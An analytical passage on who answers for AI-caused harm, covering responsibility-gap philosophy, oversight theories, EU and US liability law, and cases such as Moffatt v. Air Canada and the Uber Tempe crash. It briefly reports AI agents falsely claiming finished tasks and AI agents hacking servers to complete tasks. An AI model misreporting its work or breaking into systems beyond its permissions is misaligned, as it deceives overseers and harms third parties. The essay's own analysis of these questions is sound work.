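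In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the problem is not specific to AI. If only individuals can be responsible, it is the old problem of many hands, and if groups can be responsible too, it is a problem about collective agency. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci partly agree, but they think opaque software makes it harder to show that any individual intended a harm or could have foreseen it. Even if Llorca Albareda is right, the problem remains unsolved. Marta would still need to know whether to complain about a person or about the office, and what the office owes her if no individual there did anything wrong.

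Others accept that there is a gap but deny that it matters much. Simpson and Müller, whose 2016 paper Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. Society tolerates this, and they think it can also tolerate accidents with AI, provided the risk is as low as is technically feasible and the technology minimises the danger to each person as well as the total. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable care with AI, so the comparison assumes what it needs to show. The benefits office would probably fail Simpson and Müller's test anyway, because it could compare dates of birth before stopping a payment. Even if the gap in blame were harmless, the office would still have to explain the mistake and pay Marta back.

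### Answering without being to blame

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener agrees that there is a problem, but he thinks it is that too many people are responsible, not that there is a gap. By "responsible" he means having to answer for something, which need not involve blame. He thinks a person is responsible for a harm if they caused it and already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

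Kiener's main example, borrowed from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The child's parents can demand that he tell them what happened. He would be callous to reply that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, but he can answer briefly that he did his best and it was not enough. Kiener supports this with John Gardner's idea that reasons do not disappear when people fail to act on them. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today, and could not, has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver could not avoid the accident, but he still has reason to do the next best thing, which includes answering for it.

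On this view the officer, the engineers and the head of the office all owe Marta an answer. None of them can point to the others as an excuse, because several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm.

This does not refute Matthias if he is talking about blame, since nobody blames the lorry driver either. But Matthias says that "responsible" can mean either that someone should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs or that they deserve reactions such as resentment. Kiener shows that people can owe an explanation without having controlled the outcome, and an explanation is much of what Marta wants. He is less helpful when a dozen people owe her one, because each may wait for somebody else to give it. Kiener suggests that it may be right to ask those with more responsibility first, but he admits that their contributions are difficult to rank, because different theories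 of causation give different results.

### Accepting the role in advance

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies this view to AI agents that act too quickly for anyone to check every step. Its example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. The agent would be of little use if she had to approve each reply, so she writes down beforehand what it is for, what it may not do, which considerations matter and when it must ask her. Later she reads the logs and revises the instructions. The logs can reveal harms that no single action shows. For example, the agent may have a good reason for each meeting it declines, but a week of logs may show that it declined mostly meetings with her students.

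They argue that a role brings a duty to guard against certain harms, as a surgeon must guard against surgical harm. Someone who deploys an agent guards against harm by writing, checking and revising its instructions. Overseeing the agent in this way is part of doing that duty, so nobody needs a separate theory to connect oversight with responsibility. If harm of the relevant kind still occurs, the overseer has to answer for it, even if she was careful and could not have foreseen it.

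The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and only if they had an opportunity in the situation itself to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply that the opportunity can come earlier. For example, a driver who has the brakes checked is responding to the reasons against hitting pedestrians long before a pedestrian steps into the road.

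A careful overseer owes an explanation and can show that she was not at fault. One who wrote careless instructions or ignored the logs may also deserve blame. If the instructions were good and the system failed to follow them, the provider has to answer for it. The overseer and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm, so Baum and colleagues, like Kiener in his earlier paper, expect an abundance of responsibility rather than the gap that others see.

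All this depends on the person having had a real chance to take precautions. The head of the research group chose her agent, wrote its instructions and can turn it off. The benefits officer can only approve or reject what the tool recommends, and making him the official overseer in advance would not give him more control. Baum and colleagues say that steps taken only as a formality do not count. Their reasoning suggests that the head of the office has more to answer for than the officer, but they do not extend it to institutions, to several people who share oversight or to agents that negotiate with one another, so it leaves out most public bodies. They also leave open who must pay compensation.

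They accept the consequence that nobody should yet deploy a high-risk agent if it cannot follow such instructions or if people cannot check its logs against them. This is a practical concern, because in tests they cite, agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished.

### A claimed proof that responsibility can run out

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They offer a mathematical proof that in some groups of people and AI agents, no acceptable way of dividing up responsibility exists. They require any acceptable division to satisfy four axioms:

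- Attributability: only those who had a causal effect on a type of outcome can have a share of the responsibility for it.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share can be larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share must be above some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem concerns loops, in which people and AI agents keep reacting to one another. Each AI agent gets an autonomy score between 0 and 1, which multiplies a measure of how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve by a measure of how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let n be the number of members in the smallest loop and a the lowest score among the AI agents in such loops. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive that no member can foresee the loop's joint results with a probability above 1 − a. By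 the foreseeability axiom, the members' shares then add up to at most n × (1 − a). Outsiders can have no share, because the proof concerns outcomes they do not affect. If a is greater than 1 − 1/n, the total is less than 1 and completeness fails.

In the trading firm example, the smallest loop has three members and the lowest score is 0.621. The shares can therefore add up to 3 × 0.379, or 1.137, which is enough to cover all the responsibility. If the lowest score rises to 0.70, they can add up to only 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. More audits or oversight boards would not help unless they also reduced the agents' autonomy.

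The conclusion follows only if one accepts the axioms and the model, and real organisations depart from them in several ways. The foreseeability axiom is the least plausible. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at someone who is asleep. He can foresee the death with a probability of one in six, so if the victim dies, under the axiom he bears at most a sixth of the responsibility. Nobody else caused the death, so the other five sixths belong to no one, even though the case involves no AI and no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid such results below their threshold by assuming that the contributors' foresight adds up to at least 1.

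The size of a person's share of responsibility also depends on how one describes the outcome. One recommendation in five is wrong, so the head of the office could foresee Marta's loss with a probability of about 0.2. But the head could be nearly certain that somebody would wrongly lose a payment that month. The axiom permits a small share under the first description and almost full responsibility under the second.

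Completeness treats responsibility as a fixed whole to be divided into shares, a view Kiener rejects. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend Completeness by pointing to joint and several liability, under which a court can make any one of several defendants pay for the whole harm. That rule fits Kiener's view better, because each defendant is liable for the full amount and not just a share.

Attributability is reasonable in itself, but in this model a manager who bought the system, set its permissions and can switch it off may count as outside the loop and so, oddly, have no responsibility for what happens in it. The proof assumes that an outsider's actions don't change how the loop works, but most organisations give someone the job of changing it. The model also lets AI agents hold shares of responsibility. If only people could hold them, an officer alone in a loop with a tool could never carry full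 responsibility unless the tool's autonomy score was zero.

Tibebu and Shemtaga checked their results on 3,000 randomly generated groups. They acknowledge that this tests whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real organisations, and that the impossibility disappears if the group as a whole can be responsible. Courts and parliaments already treat organisations this way.

The benefits office has no loop as long as the tool recommends, the officer decides, and the tool does not adapt to his decisions. The theorem then allows a proper division of responsibility, but it would do so even if the officer approved all 500 recommendations unread. The theorem is useful as a warning about systems and reviewers that adjust to each other, because each then becomes harder for the other to predict.

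### Approving a decision without making it

The power to prevent something makes a person responsible only for letting it happen. The officer could have rejected the recommendation about Marta, so he is responsible for letting it through, but that does not make the decision his. Similarly, a night guard who forgets to check a door may let a burglar in, but he does not decide on the burglary.

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), thinks that endorsement is what matters. Someone who reports an AI system's conclusion without adopting it as their own has not taken up the position of a moral agent. A test that Baum and colleagues apply to machines can help tell whether a person has done so. Under this test, a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. Suppose Marta's file had contained a letter showing that she was in hospital on the days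 she was supposedly at work, and the tool had still recommended stopping her payment. If the officer would have approved anyway, the facts of her case influenced him only through the tool, and he was not the author of the decision in any useful sense. If he would have rejected the recommendation, he was using his own judgement, even if he agrees with the tool every time in practice.

Judges sign drafts by their clerks and ministers sign letters they did not write, and everyone still treats the decisions as theirs. A judge who reads the draft and questions the clerk does make the decision her own, but a minister who signs without reading is accountable for the letter without having really decided anything. Likewise, the office can discipline the officer for careless approval, and Marta can still rightly complain that nobody considered her case.

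Susienka doubts that reviewers would often override an AI system, because they would be under pressure to go along with it. She also thinks that holding them accountable for their approvals would probably not fix the deeper problem that nobody has taken responsibility for the judgement itself.

### What officials owe the people they judge

Susienka argues that judges have a duty to defendants, and doctors to patients, because of the offices they hold. They cannot pass this duty on to an AI system, even one that always reaches the same conclusions they would. They owe these people recognition respect, Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply as persons. When the stakes are high, this respect requires a human being to understand what the decision means for the particular person's life, adopt the decision as their own and communicate it. Susienka calls this bearing the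 moral weight.

If she is right, the office owes a human decision to all 500 people whose payments it stops, including the 400 whose payments it stops correctly. A man who is no longer entitled to support may still be unable to pay next month's rent, and whoever stops his payments should know this.

She argues in part that AI systems assess people using statistics about similar people, whereas everyone deserves to be judged individually. She goes too far when she says that we can learn nothing about an individual from probability. A patient learns something useful about their own prospects when a doctor says that an operation succeeds nine times out of ten. Human officials also treat people as cases, and Marta may get no more recognition from a tired officer with a long queue than from the tool.

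She is more persuasive about what officials learn from deciding. A judge who has to sentence someone in the courtroom also has to consider whether the law is a good one. An officer who sees several people lose their homes under the same rule can report that the rule is too harsh. If the tool applies the rule and nobody looks at the individual cases, the office may never find out that it is too harsh. Susienka extends this to citizens, arguing that if they leave too many of society's decisions to machines, they may lose the ability to make such judgements and the sense that those decisions are theirs.

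Susienka's view is in tension with that of Baum and colleagues, although both start from the duties of a role. Baum and colleagues think an overseer can fulfil those duties by writing good instructions and inspecting the results, without seeing each case beforehand. Susienka wants someone to consider the individual before a serious decision takes effect. The two views are compatible if organisations reserve individual human decisions for matters serious enough that a person should bear their moral weight, such as stopping someone's only income but not rescheduling a meeting.

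Even then, requiring human decisions could lead to more errors. If officers working without the tool wrongly stopped 130 payments a month instead of 100 (again an illustrative figure), 30 more people would lose money they were entitled to so that every claimant could have a human decision. Some claimants would surely prefer the more accurate procedure. Susienka does not say how much accuracy is worth giving up for a human decision, and leaves the public to debate which decisions should carry a right to one. The office could also keep the tool and have an officer properly consider each recommendation. At 15 minutes per case, 500 cases a month would take 125 hours, most of one officer's working time.

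## Which organisation the law holds liable

A court can order an organisation to pay for a harm even if no individual there deserves blame. Marta may therefore do better to claim compensation than to look for someone to blame, if she can work out whom to sue and what she has to prove. Lawyers often start with a dispute over an air fare.

### The airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied for the reduction within a week, but the airline refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words"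 but pointed out that it had linked to the policy.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers held that the airline's chatbot was just a part of its website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also held that customers did not have to check one page against another. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was the difference in fares and the rest was interest and fees.

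According to the decision, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Taken literally, this would also excuse the airline from liability for whatever its call-centre staff tell customers. Rivers described the argument as "in effect" a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Air Canada is famous for having argued this itself, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California's state senators, repeats a news article that presents Rivers's words as the airline's own.

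The ruling does not bind courts, and Business Law Today notes that it was not a court decision. Rivers decided the case against Air Canada on written submissions. An employee represented the airline, which relied on contract terms it never produced. Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman's commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the ruling as a small step beyond earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The ruling may not go even that far, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and it may have been a pre-programmed tool itself.

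It was also an easy case because the correct answer was on the airline's own website, so Rivers could find a lack of reasonable care without asking how the chatbot was built or tested. Marta's case is harder because the fault is in the tool itself, and two organisations can each blame the other.

### Three ways to reach an organisation

A claimant can argue that the organisation acted through the system, that it was careless, or that it supplied a defective product. The details differ between countries, but the claims look roughly like this:

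| Legal route | What the claimant must prove | How unpredictable behaviour makes proof harder |
|---|---|---|
| Acting through an agent | The organisation used the system for its own purposes, and the act was a wrong | Some wrongs require intention or knowledge, and nobody at the organisation may have had either |
| Negligence | The organisation owed the claimant a duty of care and broke it, and this caused foreseeable damage | The organisation can reply that no careful person would have foreseen the fault |
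| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused damage of a kind the law covers | It is hard to separate a defect from the errors that everyone expects of such a system |

Treating an AI system as a company's agent borrows from employers' vicarious liability for their employees, but that rule assumes the employee is a person who can commit a wrong, and an AI system is not a legal person. American law reaches a similar result another way. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. This may be stricter for companies than the rule for employees, because an employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was acting for private purposes, and an instrument has no purposes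 of its own.

Contract law is similar. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which an "electronic agent" can commit its user to a deal that no human reviewed. If an American benefits office let an AI agent order stationery, the office would probably have to pay for whatever the agent ordered.

Treating an AI system as an instrument shows whose act it was, but not whether the act was wrongful. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional access without authorisation. But an AI agent may break into a server because that is the quickest way to finish its task, without the knowledge of the company running it. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's version of the law over intrusions by OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI is contesting the claim.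 The case may show how far a court will extend a law written for human intruders to cover intrusions by AI agents.

Agency law can also make a supplier liable, because a company can be an agent in the legal sense. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that the vendor of an AI hiring tool was the employer's agent and therefore liable for discrimination.

In negligence law, unpredictability helps defendants less than Matthias's argument suggests. Courts in common-law countries generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have foreseen exactly how it came about. The office wrongly stops payments every month, so this kind of harm is foreseeable. Marta would argue that a careful office would have compared dates of birth and so would not have stopped her payment. To make the same argument against the provider, she would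 need to know how the tool matches names and what the provider tested, which is information the provider holds.

Negligence law would also make her claim difficult, whether or not AI was involved. In many countries it rarely compensates people who have lost only money, and courts are often reluctant to find that public bodies owe a duty of care to individual claimants. Moffatt had also lost only money, but his case fell under an exception for people who reasonably rely on a careless statement. Marta did not rely on anything the tool told her. She would probably get her payments back sooner by appealing against the decision, so she would need to claim damages mainly for the consequences, such as losing her home.

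Product liability removes the need to prove carelessness. American courts are still working out whether it applies to AI, a question the European Union has already settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward. Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* announced a bill, the AI LEAD Act, that would settle the question in the United States by classifying AI systems as products.

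### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products from after that date, and the old rules covered only products from before it, so neither would have covered a product launched that day. The EU corrected this in May 2026.

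The directive counts software as a product but exempts free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies as part of a business. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. To judge this, a court must consider, among other things, how people can be expected to use the product and how its ability to keep learning affects it. A manufacturer can therefore be liable for harm caused by what a system learned after the sale. Matthias thought that manufacturers could not be held responsible for what learning machines do, but the directive largely restores that responsibility for the purpose of compensation.

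Suppose an AI app sets the dose on a diabetic man's insulin pump, gives him far too much and puts him in hospital for a week. He does not have to show that anyone at the company was careless. He does have to prove that the app was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it, which would be nearly impossible without the company's records. The directive helps him in several steps:

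1. He presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, such as the hospital's notes and the pump's display of the dose.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It must consider trade secrets, but it can protect them with confidentiality measures. It can also order the company to present the evidence in a form that people can easily understand.
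3. If the company does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the app was defective. It presumes the same if he shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
4. Once he has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the overdose if defects of that kind typically cause such harm.
5. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. The court then presumes whichever of them he could not fully prove.

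The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that the man typed in the wrong weight. The rules still change what it can gain from secrecy. Under ordinary rules of proof, a company with poor records may win because nobody can show what its system did, but under these rules the same records could leave it unable to rebut a presumption.

A manufacturer can still escape liability for an unpredictable defect if it proves that nobody could have discovered it, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. This is hard to prove, because the test is what science could have found, not what the company knew. If proper testing would have shown that the app overdoses one user in 10,000, the defect was discoverable, even though nobody could have predicted which user. The relevant time can also include the whole period in which the manufacturer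 controls the product, and being able to supply updates counts as control. Member states may keep existing rules that deny manufacturers this defence, and may introduce new ones for specific kinds of products, so the outcome of otherwise identical cases could depend on the country.

Another defence is that the defect arose only after the sale. Manufacturers cannot use it if the defect was caused by software, an update or a missing safety update within their control.

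The directive also limits a company's ability to avoid liability by blaming a human reviewer. If a nurse approved the overdose without looking, the manufacturer still owes the patient the full amount, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the hospital. Only the patient's own fault, or that of someone he is responsible for, can reduce what he receives. When several businesses are liable under the directive, he can claim the whole sum from any of them. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, he can also sue the importer.

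None of this would help Marta much. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used purely for work, and the loss of private data, but not a stopped benefit payment. If the mistake made her clinically depressed, she could claim for the depression and the financial losses it caused. She would still have to show that a tool for checking records had failed to provide the safety she was entitled to expect.

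The directive does not make the benefits office liable either, because it covers manufacturers and some importers and distributors, but not organisations that merely use a product. An organisation can count as a manufacturer if it develops a tool for its own use, or substantially modifies one and puts it into service. Even then, a public office might not be liable, because the directive defines putting a product into service as using it in the course of a commercial activity.

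A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring fault-based claims against deployers. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against deployers therefore depend on each country's own rules on fault, while people injured by a defective product get the new help with evidence.

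Claimants get their rights under the directive through national law, which member states have to change by 9 December 2026. If a state misses the deadline, claimants normally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, because it is addressed to governments. National courts have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law.

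Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is still based on the 1985 rules. It covers "goods" and electricity, so it is doubtful whether software on its own is a product. The Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026, and Singapore published a discussion paper on AI and liability in May, but neither document changes the law.

### "The AI did it"

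California has addressed a narrower question. Under Civil Code section 1714.46 (AB 316), defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue as a defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The law has applied since 1 January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts presents it as a corollary of the IBM maxim.

The business group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They accepted its aim but feared that courts would exclude all evidence about what an AI system had done, including evidence that someone else was at fault. The final text addresses this concern by letting defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

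This makes the law weaker than it may sound, although Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls it "a simple but powerful guardrail". A provider cannot argue that it is not responsible because the AI did it, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen that the AI would do it. Unforeseeability is the part of Matthias's argument that matters in a negligence case. The claimant must also still prove the other elements of the claim.

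Senate staff knew of no defendant who had ever won with the defence the law now forbids. Their briefing also reports a warning that removing it might encourage more lawsuits and increase costs for state and local agencies that use AI. Both can be true if the law mainly affects settlements, because a claimant's lawyer no longer has to spend time and money refuting the argument. The agencies affected would include a Californian benefits office.

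### A bill about hacking by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents created by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing code and AI models. American hacking law requires intention. On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which aims to close the gap this requirement leaves. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack but did not take reasonable precautions. The federal government and the states could ask courts to stop those developers.

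The bill would also apply to operators, the businesses and people who run agents. MeriTalk says it targets operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage, which leaves it unclear whether the operator or the agent has to be reckless. In an earlier MeriTalk report, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley says users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Requiring the operator to be reckless makes more sense, since courts have no established way of deciding whether a program was reckless.

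The phrase "had reason to know" would change what a prosecutor has to prove. It would be enough to show that the company should have known what its agent could do and did too little about it, even if nobody there wanted a break-in or knew about one. This is a low threshold for a criminal offence, and Murphy says that executives could go to prison. The bill would not help someone like Marta, because it covers only hacking.

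The bill had not become law by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright published its guide. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current one ends in early January 2027, so the senators would probably have to reintroduce it. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), AI legislation has support in both parties, but its timing is uncertain because Democrats will control Congress and a Republican will remain president. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI.

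### Contracts that pass the cost to the customer

Legislators are trying to make AI companies pay for more of the harm their systems do, but the companies' contracts often shift liability to customers. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes a clause under which business customers "are solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" of Meta's AI features. Meta planned to introduce the terms on 30 October 2026 but postponed them. Its separate terms for business AI require customers to indemnify Meta, which means paying its costs if someone sues it over a customer's use of an AI agent. Customers cannot negotiate, and a business that disagrees has to stop using Meta's products commercially.

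Other AI companies want the same protection as Meta. Anthropic makes consumers responsible for all actions its system takes on their behalf. OpenAI revised its terms for a new business service in November, after lawyers told a reporter that the first version might stop customers from bringing unrelated claims. Customers still give up certain claims connected with the chatbots they set up there, according to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*.

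British customers get some protection from a 1982 law that requires suppliers of services to use reasonable care and skill. But Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* points out that this duty concerns how carefully the supplier developed the AI agent and does not guarantee that the agent's output will be correct. Suppliers often replace this duty with a promise to follow good industry practice and place the risk of wrong output on the customer.

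An injured person who never signed the contract is generally not bound by it, so Marta could still sue the provider even if the office had agreed to be "solely responsible". The directive also prevents manufacturers from using any contract to limit what they owe an injured person, so the diabetic man would keep his claim even though he clicked "I agree".

The contract can still determine who pays in the end. Suppose a court orders the maker of the insulin app to pay the man €90,000, and the clinic that gave him the app has promised to indemnify the maker. The maker pays him and then demands €90,000 from the clinic. If the clinic has only €20,000 left, the maker bears the other €70,000. The man gets his money in any case, but the maker has less reason to improve the app if it expects its customers to be able to pay. (These figures are invented, and a court might not enforce every indemnity.)

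This is a bad arrangement when the customer cannot inspect or change the system. The provider of the benefits tool can fix the name matching once for every office that uses it, while each office can only add its own checks. It makes more sense to hold an office liable for mistakes it can prevent, such as feeding the tool outdated records or giving officers no time to read the files. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) advises businesses to settle the scope of the service, the warranties, the human review and the limits on liability in the contract. An office with any bargaining power should also ask for the provider's test results, access to logs and help in answering claims, because it may have to defend decisions it cannot explain alone.

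### Whether heavy liability does more harm than good

Critics of heavy liability worry that it would slow down useful technology. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, says that Hawley's plan would have a chilling effect while the United States is competing with China. It also argues that the person who commits a crime should be held responsible for it, and compares the plan to holding a car manufacturer liable because robbers escaped in one of its cars.

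The comparison to a robber driving a car works when a person uses an AI system to commit a crime, as long as the developer took reasonable precautions. It does not fit the Hugging Face case, because no person was using the system to commit a crime. That case is more like a car leaving its parking space and driving through a shop window by itself. Most people would want the manufacturer to explain why that happened.

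The worry about competition is more serious, though how serious depends on the liability rule. A duty to take reasonable precautions costs careful companies little beyond the precautions, while liability without fault also makes them pay for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented. The EU avoids favouring foreign companies in its home market by making importers liable. But liability could still slow domestic research while a foreign rival continues the same work.

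Hawley replies that companies would take more care over how they train their agents if they had to pay for the damage. The alternative, the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge, is weaker. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the pledge at a Senate hearing because companies could stop being morally bound.

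A better objection than RedState's is that a provider that has to pay for every mistake gets no credit for the mistakes its system prevents. In the earlier illustrative figures, officers wrongly stop 130 payments a month without the tool and 100 with it, and each mistake costs a claimant €600. If the law made the provider pay for all 100, or €60,000 a month, while the office paid it a fee of €10,000, the provider would withdraw the tool. Another 30 people a month would then wrongly lose their payments.

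The provider could instead raise its fee to €70,000. If the office had to compensate claimants for its own officers' mistakes, working without the tool would cost it €78,000 a month, so it would still save €8,000 by paying the higher fee. But if the law required compensation only for the tool's mistakes, the office would have no such reason to pay more, and might go back to the procedure in which its officers make 130 mistakes.

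## Naming a person who can fairly answer

Suppose a court orders the benefits office to compensate Marta and 99 other claimants. The money comes from the office's budget, and so ultimately from taxpayers. The judgment does not settle who in the office must find out why the tool confuses people with the same name, and perhaps nobody there loses anything if the mistake is repeated. Liability gives an organisation a reason to do better, but particular people still have to do the work.

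In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies uses "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which a procedure determines the decision. The employee who delivers the decision cannot change it, and complaints never reach anyone who could. In one of his examples, KLM airline staff at Schiphol airport in 1999 shredded 440 squirrels because the animals had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following official instructions, and no one involved had to decide whether this was a good idea.

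If Marta complains to the benefits office, everyone involved could easily pass the responsibility on, and all of them may be telling the truth. The officer could tell her that the tool recommended stopping her payment, and his manager could tell her that the officer approved it. The purchasing team could point to the provider's tests, and the provider could point out that the office chose how to use the tool.

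Fixed procedures also have advantages. An official who cannot make exceptions is harder to bribe or bully, and claimants in the same position get the same treatment. So the office does not have to give every employee discretion, but each rule needs an owner who hears complaints about it and can change it.

### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

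- Causal power: they can change what the system does, or at least what happens as a result.
- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and how to prevent it.
- Self-control: they can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires attention and a clear head.
- Fitting intentions: they want to do the job properly.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together are enough for moral responsibility. It would therefore be unfair to blame a reviewer who lacked power, knowledge or self-control. A reviewer who had all three but did not care whether claimants lost money would deserve blame, and the office should not have given them the job.

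Some of the powers a reviewer appears to have are not real. Sterz and colleagues mention stop buttons that do not work and workplaces that routinely ignore what the reviewer does. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive. An officer whose manager complains every time he rejects a recommendation can still reject one, but he will seldom do so.

The officer who approved the stop to Marta's payment had the power to reject it, but his screen showed earnings without the earner's date of birth, which he needed. Suppose, for illustration, that he has 25 hours a month to review 500 recommendations. He can spend three minutes on each, and by the four-hundredth he may no longer be paying attention. If his manager judges him by the length of the queue, he also has a motive to approve quickly. He clearly meets only the first condition. It would be unfair to make him answer for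 everything that happened to Marta, though he can still answer for how he used the time he had.

The conditions don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues say this is deliberate, because the answer depends on the context. But it makes the conditions hard to apply after an accident, since whenever a reviewer misses a mistake, someone can argue that the reviewer's knowledge was not "sufficient". The conditions are more useful for noticing a bad assignment before anything goes wrong.

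Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act has a shorter list. It requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The duty would normally apply to a tool that helps a public authority decide who keeps a benefit, but the 2026 amending law postponed it for such systems to December 2027. Authority corresponds to causal power, and competence and training mostly to knowledge. Support could include enough time, but the Article does not specify this.

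Because Article 26(2) puts the duty on the deployer, an office that appoints a reviewer without real authority is in breach. But the Article does not mention motive, so an office could appoint a well-trained officer with full authority and then pay him a bonus for every payment he stops. Employers cannot see people's intentions, but they can influence them through how they design the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers may be unable to stop a reviewer with bad intentions, but that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

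### The Uber crash in Tempe

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for situations where a human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame for not realising that a valve was stuck open. An indicator light had misled them because it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed.

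On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside crosswalks. It kept reclassifying her and so failed to predict her path. Uber had also arranged for the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever its own software was driving.

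The Board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. An attentive operator, it found, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively, and not taking measures against the complacency that automation tends to produce. Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one the autumn before the crash. It recorded its operators at work but rarely reviewed the recordings.

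Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family less than two weeks after the crash.

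Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. She had brakes and a steering wheel, could have seen the road, and knew she was supposed to watch it. Her self-control is more debatable. Sterz and colleagues use almost the same job, overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, as their example of work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Uber could have kept the second person in the car or checked the recordings. It was fair to make Vasquez answer for looking at her phone, but no court made the person at Uber who decided to leave her alone in the car explain that decision.

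### A jury divides the fault
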